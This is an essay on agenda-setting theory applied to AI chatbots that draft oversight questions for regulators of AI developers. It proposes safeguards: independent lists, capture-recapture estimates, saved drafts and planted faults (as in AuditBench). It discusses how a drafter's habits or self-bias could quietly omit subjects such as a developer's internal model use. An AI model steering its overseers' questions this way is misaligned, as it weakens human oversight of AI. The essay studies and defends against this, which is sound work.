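In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) observed that sociologists studying American communities kept finding power in a few hands, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. Stone (2006) explains in a commentary that Bachrach and Baratz were criticising Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) and offering a third view. In their view, a person can exercise power by winning a dispute over a decision, but also by keeping a matter from coming up at all. Anyone who studies only the decisions a town council makes will miss the second kind.

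It is hard to study something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz called a matter kept off the agenda a "nondecision". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the term helps researchers see where to look but is not useful for analysis, and that it mixes up covert control by particular people with a general bias in how an institution works.

A chatbot's omissions are easier to study than a council's. A researcher can request the same draft hundreds of times and count the subjects that never appear, much as Allaham and Diakopoulos counted the harms that GPT-4 left out. Debnam's second complaint is harder to answer, because a subject could be missing either because the model deliberately avoids it or because it was trained on little text about it, and the count would be the same.

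### News coverage and voters' priorities

Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972) found that the issues the news covered most during the 1968 presidential campaign largely matched the issues that uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important. Most later studies of this kind have found correlations of at least 0.5 between the two.

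News coverage and public concern can match without the coverage causing the concern. Editors may cover what their audience already worries about, or a war may alarm editors and audience alike. Some researchers have therefore tracked coverage and opinion over many years, and found that public concern about problems such as crime and inflation rose and fell with coverage. But events could still have driven both the coverage and the concern.

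*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) settled the direction of cause by changing the news that participants watched. The researchers paid residents of the New Haven area $20 to take part in a six-day study of television news. On the first day, participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On the next four, they watched what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive. On the last day, participants rated the problems again.

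In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totalling about 18 minutes, on weaknesses in America's defences, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight problems and did not move in the other group's. In the second experiment, with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Stories about inflation had no effect, perhaps because participants had already given it an average of 18.5 points out of 20.

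The coverage also changed how participants judged President Carter, an effect that Iyengar and colleagues call priming. In the second experiment, the correlation between ratings of Carter on defence and of his overall performance was 0.88 among those who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. An official whose list contains six questions about refusals might likewise judge a developer mainly on refusals.

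These experiments were small, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions, rather than individuals, to a version of the news, so they had fewer independent comparisons than the number of participants suggests. The effects lasted at least a day, but nobody measured them for longer. Because participants rated a printed list of eight problems, the results show that coverage changes how much weight people give to problems they are reminded of, but not that it makes them forget the rest.

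People who knew more about politics were less affected. They argued with the stories more often, for example by calling a report on toxic waste overdone, and those who argued more changed their ratings less. An experienced evaluator may resist a draft's emphasis in the same way, but the viewers couldn't argue with stories the researchers had cut.

### A flying club chooses its aircraft

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet. Members had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred but disagreed strongly about those, and they would meet once to decide by majority vote. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members with preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to steer the vote.

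To see how an agenda can do this, suppose the club has three groups of equal size and must choose between training, touring and aerobatic planes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | Touring | Aerobatic |
| B | Touring | Aerobatic | Training |
| C | Aerobatic | Training | Touring |

Two groups prefer training planes to touring planes, two prefer touring to aerobatic, and two prefer aerobatic to training. Whichever type wins the first vote will lose to the remaining type. A chair who wants touring planes can therefore hold the first vote between training and aerobatic planes, which aerobatic planes will win, and the second between aerobatic and touring planes.

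Besides the club's vote, Plott and Levine ran several series of laboratory experiments, also reported in an earlier version of the work (Levine and Plott 1975). They concluded that "within a range of circumstances" controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly what the influence depended on.

Members could try to defend themselves by voting tactically, for example against their favourite in an early round to keep out something worse. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), earlier theory held that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over people who vote honestly at every step, but much less over people who vote tactically. But that theory covered only one type of agenda. Legislatures such as Congress also use other types, and with these included, the agenda matters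 more even when everybody votes tactically.

This kind of control mostly concerns committees, such as a group of legislators deciding which questions to put to an AI company. A single official with consistent preferences who compared every option would make the same choice regardless of their order. But a chatbot can also influence a single official by how it groups the options. If it first asks whether the questions should focus on harmful requests or on copyright, and the official picks one, the developer's internal use of the model may never come up.

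### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a simpler form of agenda control. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote for or against it. If residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Residents can't propose a different figure, so they approve any budget they like at least as much as the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences.

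The same reasoning applies to questions. Suppose a regulator will send a developer 100 questions, some about misuse by customers and the rest about the developer's internal use of the model. The official who approves the list would prefer 50 about misuse, and dislikes having ten too many as much as having ten too few. If the official rejects the draft, the regulator will send last year's list, which has only 20 about misuse.

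Last year's list is 30 away from the official's ideal, so the official will accept any draft that is no further away than that:

highest number accepted = 50 + (50 − 20) = 80

A drafter that wants 90 questions about misuse will therefore propose 80, and the official will approve them. That leaves only 20 about internal use, when the official wanted 50. If the official could freely amend the draft, it would end up with 50 questions of each kind, whatever the drafter wanted. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar point about elections, where free competition between proposals normally leads to the amount the middle voter wants.

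The fallback makes a large difference.

| Misuse questions in the fallback list | Most the official will accept | What a drafter that wants 90 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The proposer gains more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper design. They also predicted that Oregon school districts with a low legal fallback budget would spend more than similar districts with a high one, but they were still working on a test of this in 1978.

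The US Congress was then considering a plan to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a starting point of zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the plan could strengthen agencies whose work nobody wanted to lose, since the alternative to an agency's proposal would be no programme at all. A regulator that starts every inquiry with a blank page may be in a similar position. Last year's questions, even if dated, give the official something to compare with the draft and a reason to reject a bad one.

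Agenda control also has advantages. Romer and Rosenthal note that it takes little effort and always produces a decision, whereas open competition can cycle through the options without settling on one, as the flying club might have done. An official with one afternoon to write to a developer may reasonably accept an imperfect draft to get the letter sent.

The model also offers less support for the fear of narrowing than it might seem to. The official never ends up with a list they consider worse than the fallback. If the fallback is the list they would have written alone, the draft can only help or make no difference. They lose only in comparison with a better list that nobody proposed. A draft can cause narrowing only if the official misjudges it, for example by failing to notice that a subject is missing. The model rules this out because its voters know exactly what they are voting on.

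### When editing is cheap and when it is costly

Unlike voters in a school referendum, an official can usually edit the proposal. The model can be extended to include editing, which the official would rather avoid. Suppose rewriting the list is as unwelcome to the official as sending one that is ten questions away from the ideal. The official will then send any draft with 40 to 60 misuse questions unchanged and rewrite any other. If editing is as unwelcome as being 30 or more questions away, the official never edits, so the choice is again between accepting and rejecting the draft.

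Chatbots make many edits easy. An official can ask for half the questions to be about internal use and get a new list in seconds. British MPs have even more freedom, since they can table their own questions on almost any subject a minister is responsible for. Editing gets harder once lawyers have cleared the list or three other agencies have agreed to it. The draft probably has the most influence then, because reopening one question may mean reopening all of them.

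How hard it is to correct a draft also depends on what is wrong with it. An official can change the balance between two subjects with one instruction, but one who hasn't thought of internal use can't ask for questions about it, however easy the software makes editing. On that subject, the official has no more control than a voter has over the budget on a ballot paper.

### Influence without aims

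Romer and Rosenthal's proposer acts strategically, but a chatbot can have a similar effect without pursuing a goal. If it tends to write 75 misuse questions in every 100, the official in the example will accept all 75, because 75 is closer to 50 than 20 is. Iyengar and colleagues thought television news worked in much the same way. In their view, newsroom routines, internal rivalries and commercial pressure left editors little room for political motives, but the political consequences were still enormous.

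A proposer without aims has less control over the approver. A proposer that wants 90 offers 80 if it knows the official would reject 90. A chatbot that writes 90 out of habit offers 90 anyway, and the official rejects the draft. The chatbot's habit has the most influence when it falls within what the official will tolerate. Its draft can also end up at the limit of what the official will accept by accident, if the official keeps asking for "fewer about misuse" and stops at the first version that is better than last year's list.

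A drafter that was steering the official would adjust its proposals to what it knew about the official and the fallback if the official rejected them. A habit such as self-bias leaves a regular pattern that overseers can find, but every regulator using the drafter could get questions with the same gaps.

### Screening before anyone reviews the draft

Sometimes the approver sees only part of the draft. When a model can write thousands of questions, software has to discard most of them before a person reads any, as the filter in Perez and colleagues' project did. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) measured how much this kind of screening determines what experts would receive.

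Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B-IT, wrote 32,000 statements for personality questionnaires, covering 20 attributes such as being curious, anxious or humble. An embedding model then turned each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Software used those numbers to remove statements that were redundant or did not group reliably with others, and ranked the rest by how well they matched the definition of their attribute. It then used the remaining statements to assemble forms for experts to review. Each form had 40 main statements, two for each attribute, and 40 alternates.

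Every form that Brooks could evaluate had all 20 attributes. Brooks found that forms built from the same statements with different embedding models shared a median of only 6 of their 40 main statements. The choice of embedding model affected both the screening and the ranking. Brooks used two screening methods, and forms that differed only in whether a statement had to pass one method or both shared a median of 29 main statements.

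The embedding models gave broadly similar rankings, and their forms overlapped more than forms drawn at random, which would have shared fewer than one statement on average. But about 400 statements were candidates for the two main places for each attribute in a form, so small differences near the top of the rankings changed which ones were selected. The models also sometimes matched the same statement to different attributes. Three of the five matched a statement about acknowledging another person's superior skill most closely to humility, while the other two matched it to compassion.

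The study included no experts or respondents, so it can't show whether one form was better than another or whether experts would have reached different conclusions from them. Two different statements about curiosity, for example, may measure it equally well. The forms still covered the 20 attributes, but only because Brooks had chosen those attributes in advance and reserved places for each.

The screening was less reliable before those reserved places were filled. Each batch of 80 statements began with 20 for each of four attributes. Under the stricter of the two screening methods, an attribute lost all its statements in 119 of 1,596 cases with one embedding model and in 27 of 1,600 with another. The final forms could fill these gaps because they drew on 20 batches for each trait. A regulator that generated only one batch might have no other statements to use.

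An official who has a chatbot write 200 questions and uses software to pick the best twelve would face the same difficulty. The twelve might look varied and complete, and the official could reject any of them, but a technical setting the official never chose may have determined which questions made the list. Brooks therefore recommends also showing experts strong candidates that narrowly missed a place and a record of what the software removed at each stage, because nobody can reconstruct this from the final list.

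## Which safeguards keep people in control of what gets asked?

Officials who can see which questions the software rejected are still starting from what the software produced. They can avoid this by writing their own questions before they open the draft. The draft then can't influence their list, and they can compare the two. In the invented case of the twelve questions, an official who had already written down "internal use" would quickly see that the draft lacked it.

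### Writing a list before reading the draft

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a practice in which accountants record their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100 before they see any AI output. The proposed software would hide the AI's answer until they had done so. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or just commit accountants to their own mistakes.

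Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the timing of AI help on 393 people. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents about a contaminated town and write an essay recommending a decision. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the final third, some throughout and some never. The researchers counted how many of the valid arguments in the documents each essay used, which is a rough measure of coverage.

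| Access to the chatbot | Valid arguments in 10 minutes | Valid arguments in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Throughout | 3.26 | 4.42 |
| Final third | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| Never | 3.03 | 5.12 |

With ten minutes to write, people who had the chatbot at the start found significantly more arguments than those who had it at the end. With thirty minutes, people who had it at the end found more, but the differences were not statistically significant. Late access made the thirty-minute essays more balanced, with a gap of 3.42 between arguments for and against, compared with 4.41 for people who had no chatbot. An official with an afternoon may therefore gain from writing questions before reading the AI's draft, while one with ten minutes should probably start with the draft.

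A trial with doctors gives less support to writing before seeing the AI's draft. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians risked little by relying on it. Officials would risk more if the AI's draft omitted a subject they knew about.

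*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately before a person approves the final choice. Separate judgements gave better results than advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. This approach should suit questions even better than diagnoses, because an official can usually send questions from both the person's list and the AI's, while a doctor has to choose between conflicting diagnoses.

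An official who writes a list of questions before reading the AI's draft can still lose some of them by rewriting the list afterward. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people came up with an idea and then refined it with an AI, and their ideas became less varied when the AI made suggestions or led the work, though this was an exploratory result. An official should therefore save the original list and add to it, so that a colleague can see which subjects disappeared after the official read the AI's draft.

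### Prompts and delays

Software can also make people think before they accept an AI's suggestions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait for it or click to request it. Others saw it immediately with an explanation.

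When the AI was wrong, people whose software added delays and extra steps followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who used AI without them. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People without AI got 49% of the same items right, so the delays and extra steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Over all the items, both groups with AI did better than people without it. Participants rated the software with extra steps as more complex, which may tempt an office to switch those steps off.

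Asking people to question an AI's plan has worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if one step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

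People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than the control group. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that looking for assumptions made people's feedback less accurate than having no prompt. Yet participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so an official's opinion of a prompt may be a poor guide to whether it works. GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions, so this check on an AI's work depended on another AI draft.

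These two experiments tested whether people caught wrong content. To find subjects the draft leaves out, officials need a prompt to look beyond it. Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCues*, tested something closer to this with 146 people, who used a chatbot to research one of two topics for up to 25 minutes. Half saw regular reminders to check sources, ask follow-up questions or consider perspectives they had not explored.

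The reminders made people's queries more varied when the topic was whether students should listen to music during exams, but the increase was small enough to be chance when the topic was whether to ban social media for under-16s. Singh and colleagues suggest that reminders help more with unfamiliar topics. People who received reminders were also more confident in their conclusions, but the researchers have not yet reported whether those people learned more. Even when queries are more varied, they can all miss the same important subject.

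A regulator could go further and refuse to approve a draft until the official has named subjects missing from it. This practice has some support from the hospitality managers, who made smaller errors when they had to think of further causes, although they were estimating frequencies rather than reviewing questions. It takes a few minutes, and an official who runs out of ideas may wrongly conclude that the draft is complete.

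A grid can make the search more systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for finding hazards in machines. For every action a person or device can take, the software creates a slot for each of four ways the action could be unsafe. The AI has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

An official could make a grid with subjects as rows and stages of a model's life as columns, including training, use by the developer's staff and public release. An empty "use by staff" column would be easy to notice. But in Tetteh and colleagues' tool, an AI also writes the list of actions, so if it omits one, there is no empty slot to show the omission. People should therefore choose the rows and columns, preferably using several published taxonomies.

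### Using more than one drafter

A second AI drafter could suggest some of the questions the first one misses. If it comes from a different developer than the target model, it may also reduce self-bias. But overseers would have another draft to read, leaving them less time to look for questions that both drafts omit.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a similar idea on AI reviewers. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller Google model did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing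 its own work.

Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar errors. Leading models from different companies may therefore omit the same subjects, as GPT-4 and Mistral's model did.

An overseer could instead ask one model for many questions and keep a varied selection. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared 200 product ideas from people with 200 from GPT-4 and found that GPT-4's ideas were more alike. After a language model rephrased all 400, 80% to 90% of the difference remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than their wording. A filter that only removes similarly worded questions could therefore leave many versions of one idea. Sorting questions by subject would work better, but no filter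 can supply questions the model never wrote.

Asking a model to write from different points of view addresses the problem earlier. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten AI characters produced 300 story plots for human writers to draw on. A regulator might ask a model to write questions as a patient, an insurer and a disgruntled engineer. All three sets would still come from the same model, so a real engineer's list would better show what the model's questions lack.

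### Keeping the instructions and the rejected questions

Records of the drafting process let a second person find out why a subject is missing from the questions, though they don't add any questions themselves. The official may have asked the model only for questions about refusals, the model may have left the subject out, software may have filtered it out, or the official may have deleted it. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

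Park and colleagues' system kept both the AI's draft of each report and the version the student submitted, so they could tell that students had rarely edited the drafts. The four practitioners who reviewed the audits wanted to know what the students had tested, whether they could repeat an attack after a fix, and whether the auditing agents were reliable. The dashboard counted the tests in each category, which would help a reader spot a neglected category if it was on the list.

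Tetteh and colleagues' tool records every request to a model, including the time, the model's name and its settings. To limit the data it keeps, it stores only a digital fingerprint of each request and reply by default. If someone alters the text, the fingerprint no longer matches, but nobody can read the text from the fingerprint. A regulator that wants to know which questions it rejected would need to keep the full text. That text would need secure storage, since officials' instructions may contain a company's secrets and the rejected questions would show the company what the regulator chose not to pursue.

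The same tool blocks an engineer from exporting a report that fails its automatic checks unless the engineer gives a written reason, which the tool saves. A regulator could similarly ask for a one-line explanation whenever an official deletes the only question on a subject. Tetteh and colleagues' experiments measured the quality of the tool's analyses but not whether its records helped anyone find an omission, so the case for record-keeping rests mainly on common sense.

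### Planting known faults

Testers can also train a fault into a model and see whether a set of questions reveals it, as *AuditBench* did. This shows whether the questions work on at least one real fault, which a reviewer's opinion of them can't show. It can also give a rough estimate of what the questions miss. Suppose testers plant ten faults, and the questions reveal six of them along with twelve faults that nobody planted. If planted faults are as easy to find as natural ones, those twelve are about 60% of the natural faults. The model would then have about 20 natural faults, eight of them still undiscovered.

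That condition is hard to meet, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. Testers also need a copy of the model that they can train, which few outside overseers have. A regulator that sends written questions can't plant misconduct in a company, but it could take an incident from another company and check whether its questions would have uncovered it. A manager could also remove an important subject from a draft, see whether the official reviewing it notices, and restore the subject before the letter goes out. These simpler checks are untested.

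### Estimating what both lists miss

An overseer who has two separate lists can estimate how much is missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. According to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after inspection.

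Suppose a person lists 20 concerns about a model and an AI drafter lists 30, with 12 in common. The drafter has found 12 of the person's 20 concerns, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the concerns there are, its 30 are 60% of the total, which must be 50. The formula, which El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give for two people inspecting software, is:

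estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists = 20 × 30 ÷ 12 = 50

The two lists contain 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different concerns, so about 12 are missing from both. The calculation is quick, but matching the lists requires judgement. If the official decides that "theft of the model" and "cybersecurity" are the same concern, the overlap rises. An overlap of 15 would reduce the estimated total from about 50 to 40.

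The formula also assumes that finding a concern on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. Suppose the person reads the draft before writing a list of 20, and the overlap rises to 18. The estimated total falls to 20 × 30 ÷ 18, or about 33. The two lists contain 32 different concerns, so only one seems to be missing. If there are really 50, the number missing has risen from 12 to 18, because the person copied concerns from the draft instead of adding new ones. More copying lowers the estimate of missing concerns while raising the actual number.

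Shared blind spots have the same effect even if neither list influences the other. Suppose that 20 of the 50 concerns are famous and 30 are obscure. The person lists 16 famous concerns and four obscure ones, and the drafter lists 18 famous and 12 obscure. By chance, the lists would share about 14.4 famous concerns and 1.6 obscure ones, or 16 in all. The estimate is 37.5 instead of 50 because the formula treats every concern as equally easy to find. The famous concerns make both lists look more complete than they are.

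| How the lists came about | On both lists | Estimated total | Apparently missing | Really missing, if there are 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, all concerns equally easy to find | 12 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| Separately, some concerns famous | 16 | 37.5 | 3.5 | 16 |
| The person read the draft first | 18 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 18 |

The estimate leaves out concerns that neither the official nor the drafter could have thought of. If the first example also had 20 such concerns, the true total would be 70, but the lists would be the same and the formula would still give 50. This is a serious weakness when the official has learned about AI risks from the same reports and articles that the drafter's developer used for training.

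Software engineers disagree about whether two lists are enough. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 faults under 48 combinations of conditions. For two inspectors, they recommend Chapman's slightly different formula, which gives 49 in the first example. They note that a rough estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to reinspect a document.

For example, if inspectors have found 20 of 30 faults but the formula puts the total at 24, they will think they have found 83% when they have found 67%. Both figures are above a target of 57%, so the error doesn't change whether they meet it. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the formula is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates are substantially too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of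 Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also attributes underestimates to unmet assumptions.

The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers look for different things. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, describes one paper in which four human reviewers found 14 valid flaws and an AI found 14 others. Because the two lists share no flaws, the simple formula would divide by zero, and Chapman's would give an estimated total of 224. A large estimated gap is therefore a reason for an overseer to keep looking, but a small one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

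Testers who can run many sessions can also use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The estimate is based on the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 200 sessions have produced six such kinds, the chance is about 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. But if a tester recalculates after every session and stops at the first low figure, that figure may be low only by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the tester checks.

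Their basic method assumes that the sessions are a random sample of what users will ask after release, and an extension allows for a known difference between the two. The method therefore suits tests built from real user requests better than tests built from scenarios an AI has invented, and it can't be used on twelve questions to a company. It also measures how often new failures would occur, not how bad they would be, so a disastrous failure that occurs once in a million sessions would hardly affect the result.

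### What the law requires

These practices are voluntary unless a law or an institution's own rules require them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and border control, to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the amendment that postponed the duty.

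Article 14 does not specify who should write an overseer's questions, and it probably does not cover a chatbot that drafts them, because questioning AI companies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, and an official might describe drafting that way. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent subjects from being left out of the questions, since Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors.

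The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for audits would have two people write separate lists of subjects to ask about. The Act does not require this of the European Commission, which also need not state in its formal requests to developers how officials drafted them.

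Parliaments could require members to disclose their use of AI. British MPs already mark a written question with the letter R if they have a relevant financial interest, so a mark for AI would be easy to add. But the same mark would apply to an MP who used a chatbot to correct the grammar and one who asked it to suggest ten subjects. Requiring MPs to declare who chose the subject would be more informative, though clerks would have to take their word for it.

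In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK's AI Security Institute develops questions to test what AI models know. The institute starts with risk models, which set out who might cause harm with AI and how. Government experts help to refine these risk models. The institute then writes questions from the point of view of a likely user, avoiding ones that read like an exam or have answers that are easy to find online.

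People or AI systems try to answer the questions, and staff revise them, usually two or three times. Experts write the guidance for grading each answer. A model does most of the grading because experts would be too slow and expensive, but for a substantially new model the institute generally checks the automated grades against expert grades for 50 answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain how people control the subjects and the standard for a good answer, but don't say who writes the first draft of a question or whether an AI may do so. The repeated reviews should catch unclear questions, but how well the questions cover the risks depends mostly on the models of risk.

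Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An independent auditor could still let AI draft the audit questions, even the developer's own chatbot. The auditor's contract could require people to write the questions without AI, or at least require a record of which model helped.

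Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals for government evaluation of advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might learn things that a written questionnaire would miss, such as how staff use an unreleased model. But unless the rules say otherwise, they could also rely on the company's AI tools to decide what to ask. Congress could let the evaluators choose their questions and still require them to save any AI drafts.

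### The objection to drafting by people alone

Banning AI drafts would be the simplest rule, but it would leave the questions to people, who are slow and also miss a great deal. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review which found that software inspections catch only 57% of faults on average. In *PRISM*'s example, a single paper chosen as an illustration, human reviewers and the AI each found 14 flaws. Seven of the human reviewers' findings concerned the design of experiments, while five of the AI's concerned the limits of the method and where it applies, which the human reviewers had largely neglected. A journal that banned the AI would have missed half of these flaws.

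Automated questions can also reveal failures that existing tests miss. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes software that searches for questions a model gets wrong. The paper combined these failures with an equal number from standard benchmarks and sorted them all by type. Few types contained failures from both sources, and many contained only failures found by the software. The failures found by the software also fell into smaller groups, so some of the extra types may be finer divisions of the same problem. The result supports adding automated questions to existing tests more than replacing one with the other.

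A regulator can use questions from both people and AI if it collects them separately. An official spends half an hour writing a list without AI, while a colleague asks a chatbot for a draft and saves the prompt. The official then marks which concerns appear on both lists, estimates how many are missing from both, and uses a published taxonomy to look for more. Each question keeps a label showing its source, so a reviewer can later check whether all the important subjects came from one source.

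Writing a separate list takes longer than editing a draft, and an official who knows little about AI may come up with very few questions. In that case someone else should write the list, such as an engineer, a former employee of the developer or a group that represents people the system affects. If the regulator has room for only twelve questions, officials should choose the subjects first and then pick the best question on each. Choosing the twelve best-written questions would favour the drafter, which can produce any number of polished questions about refusals.
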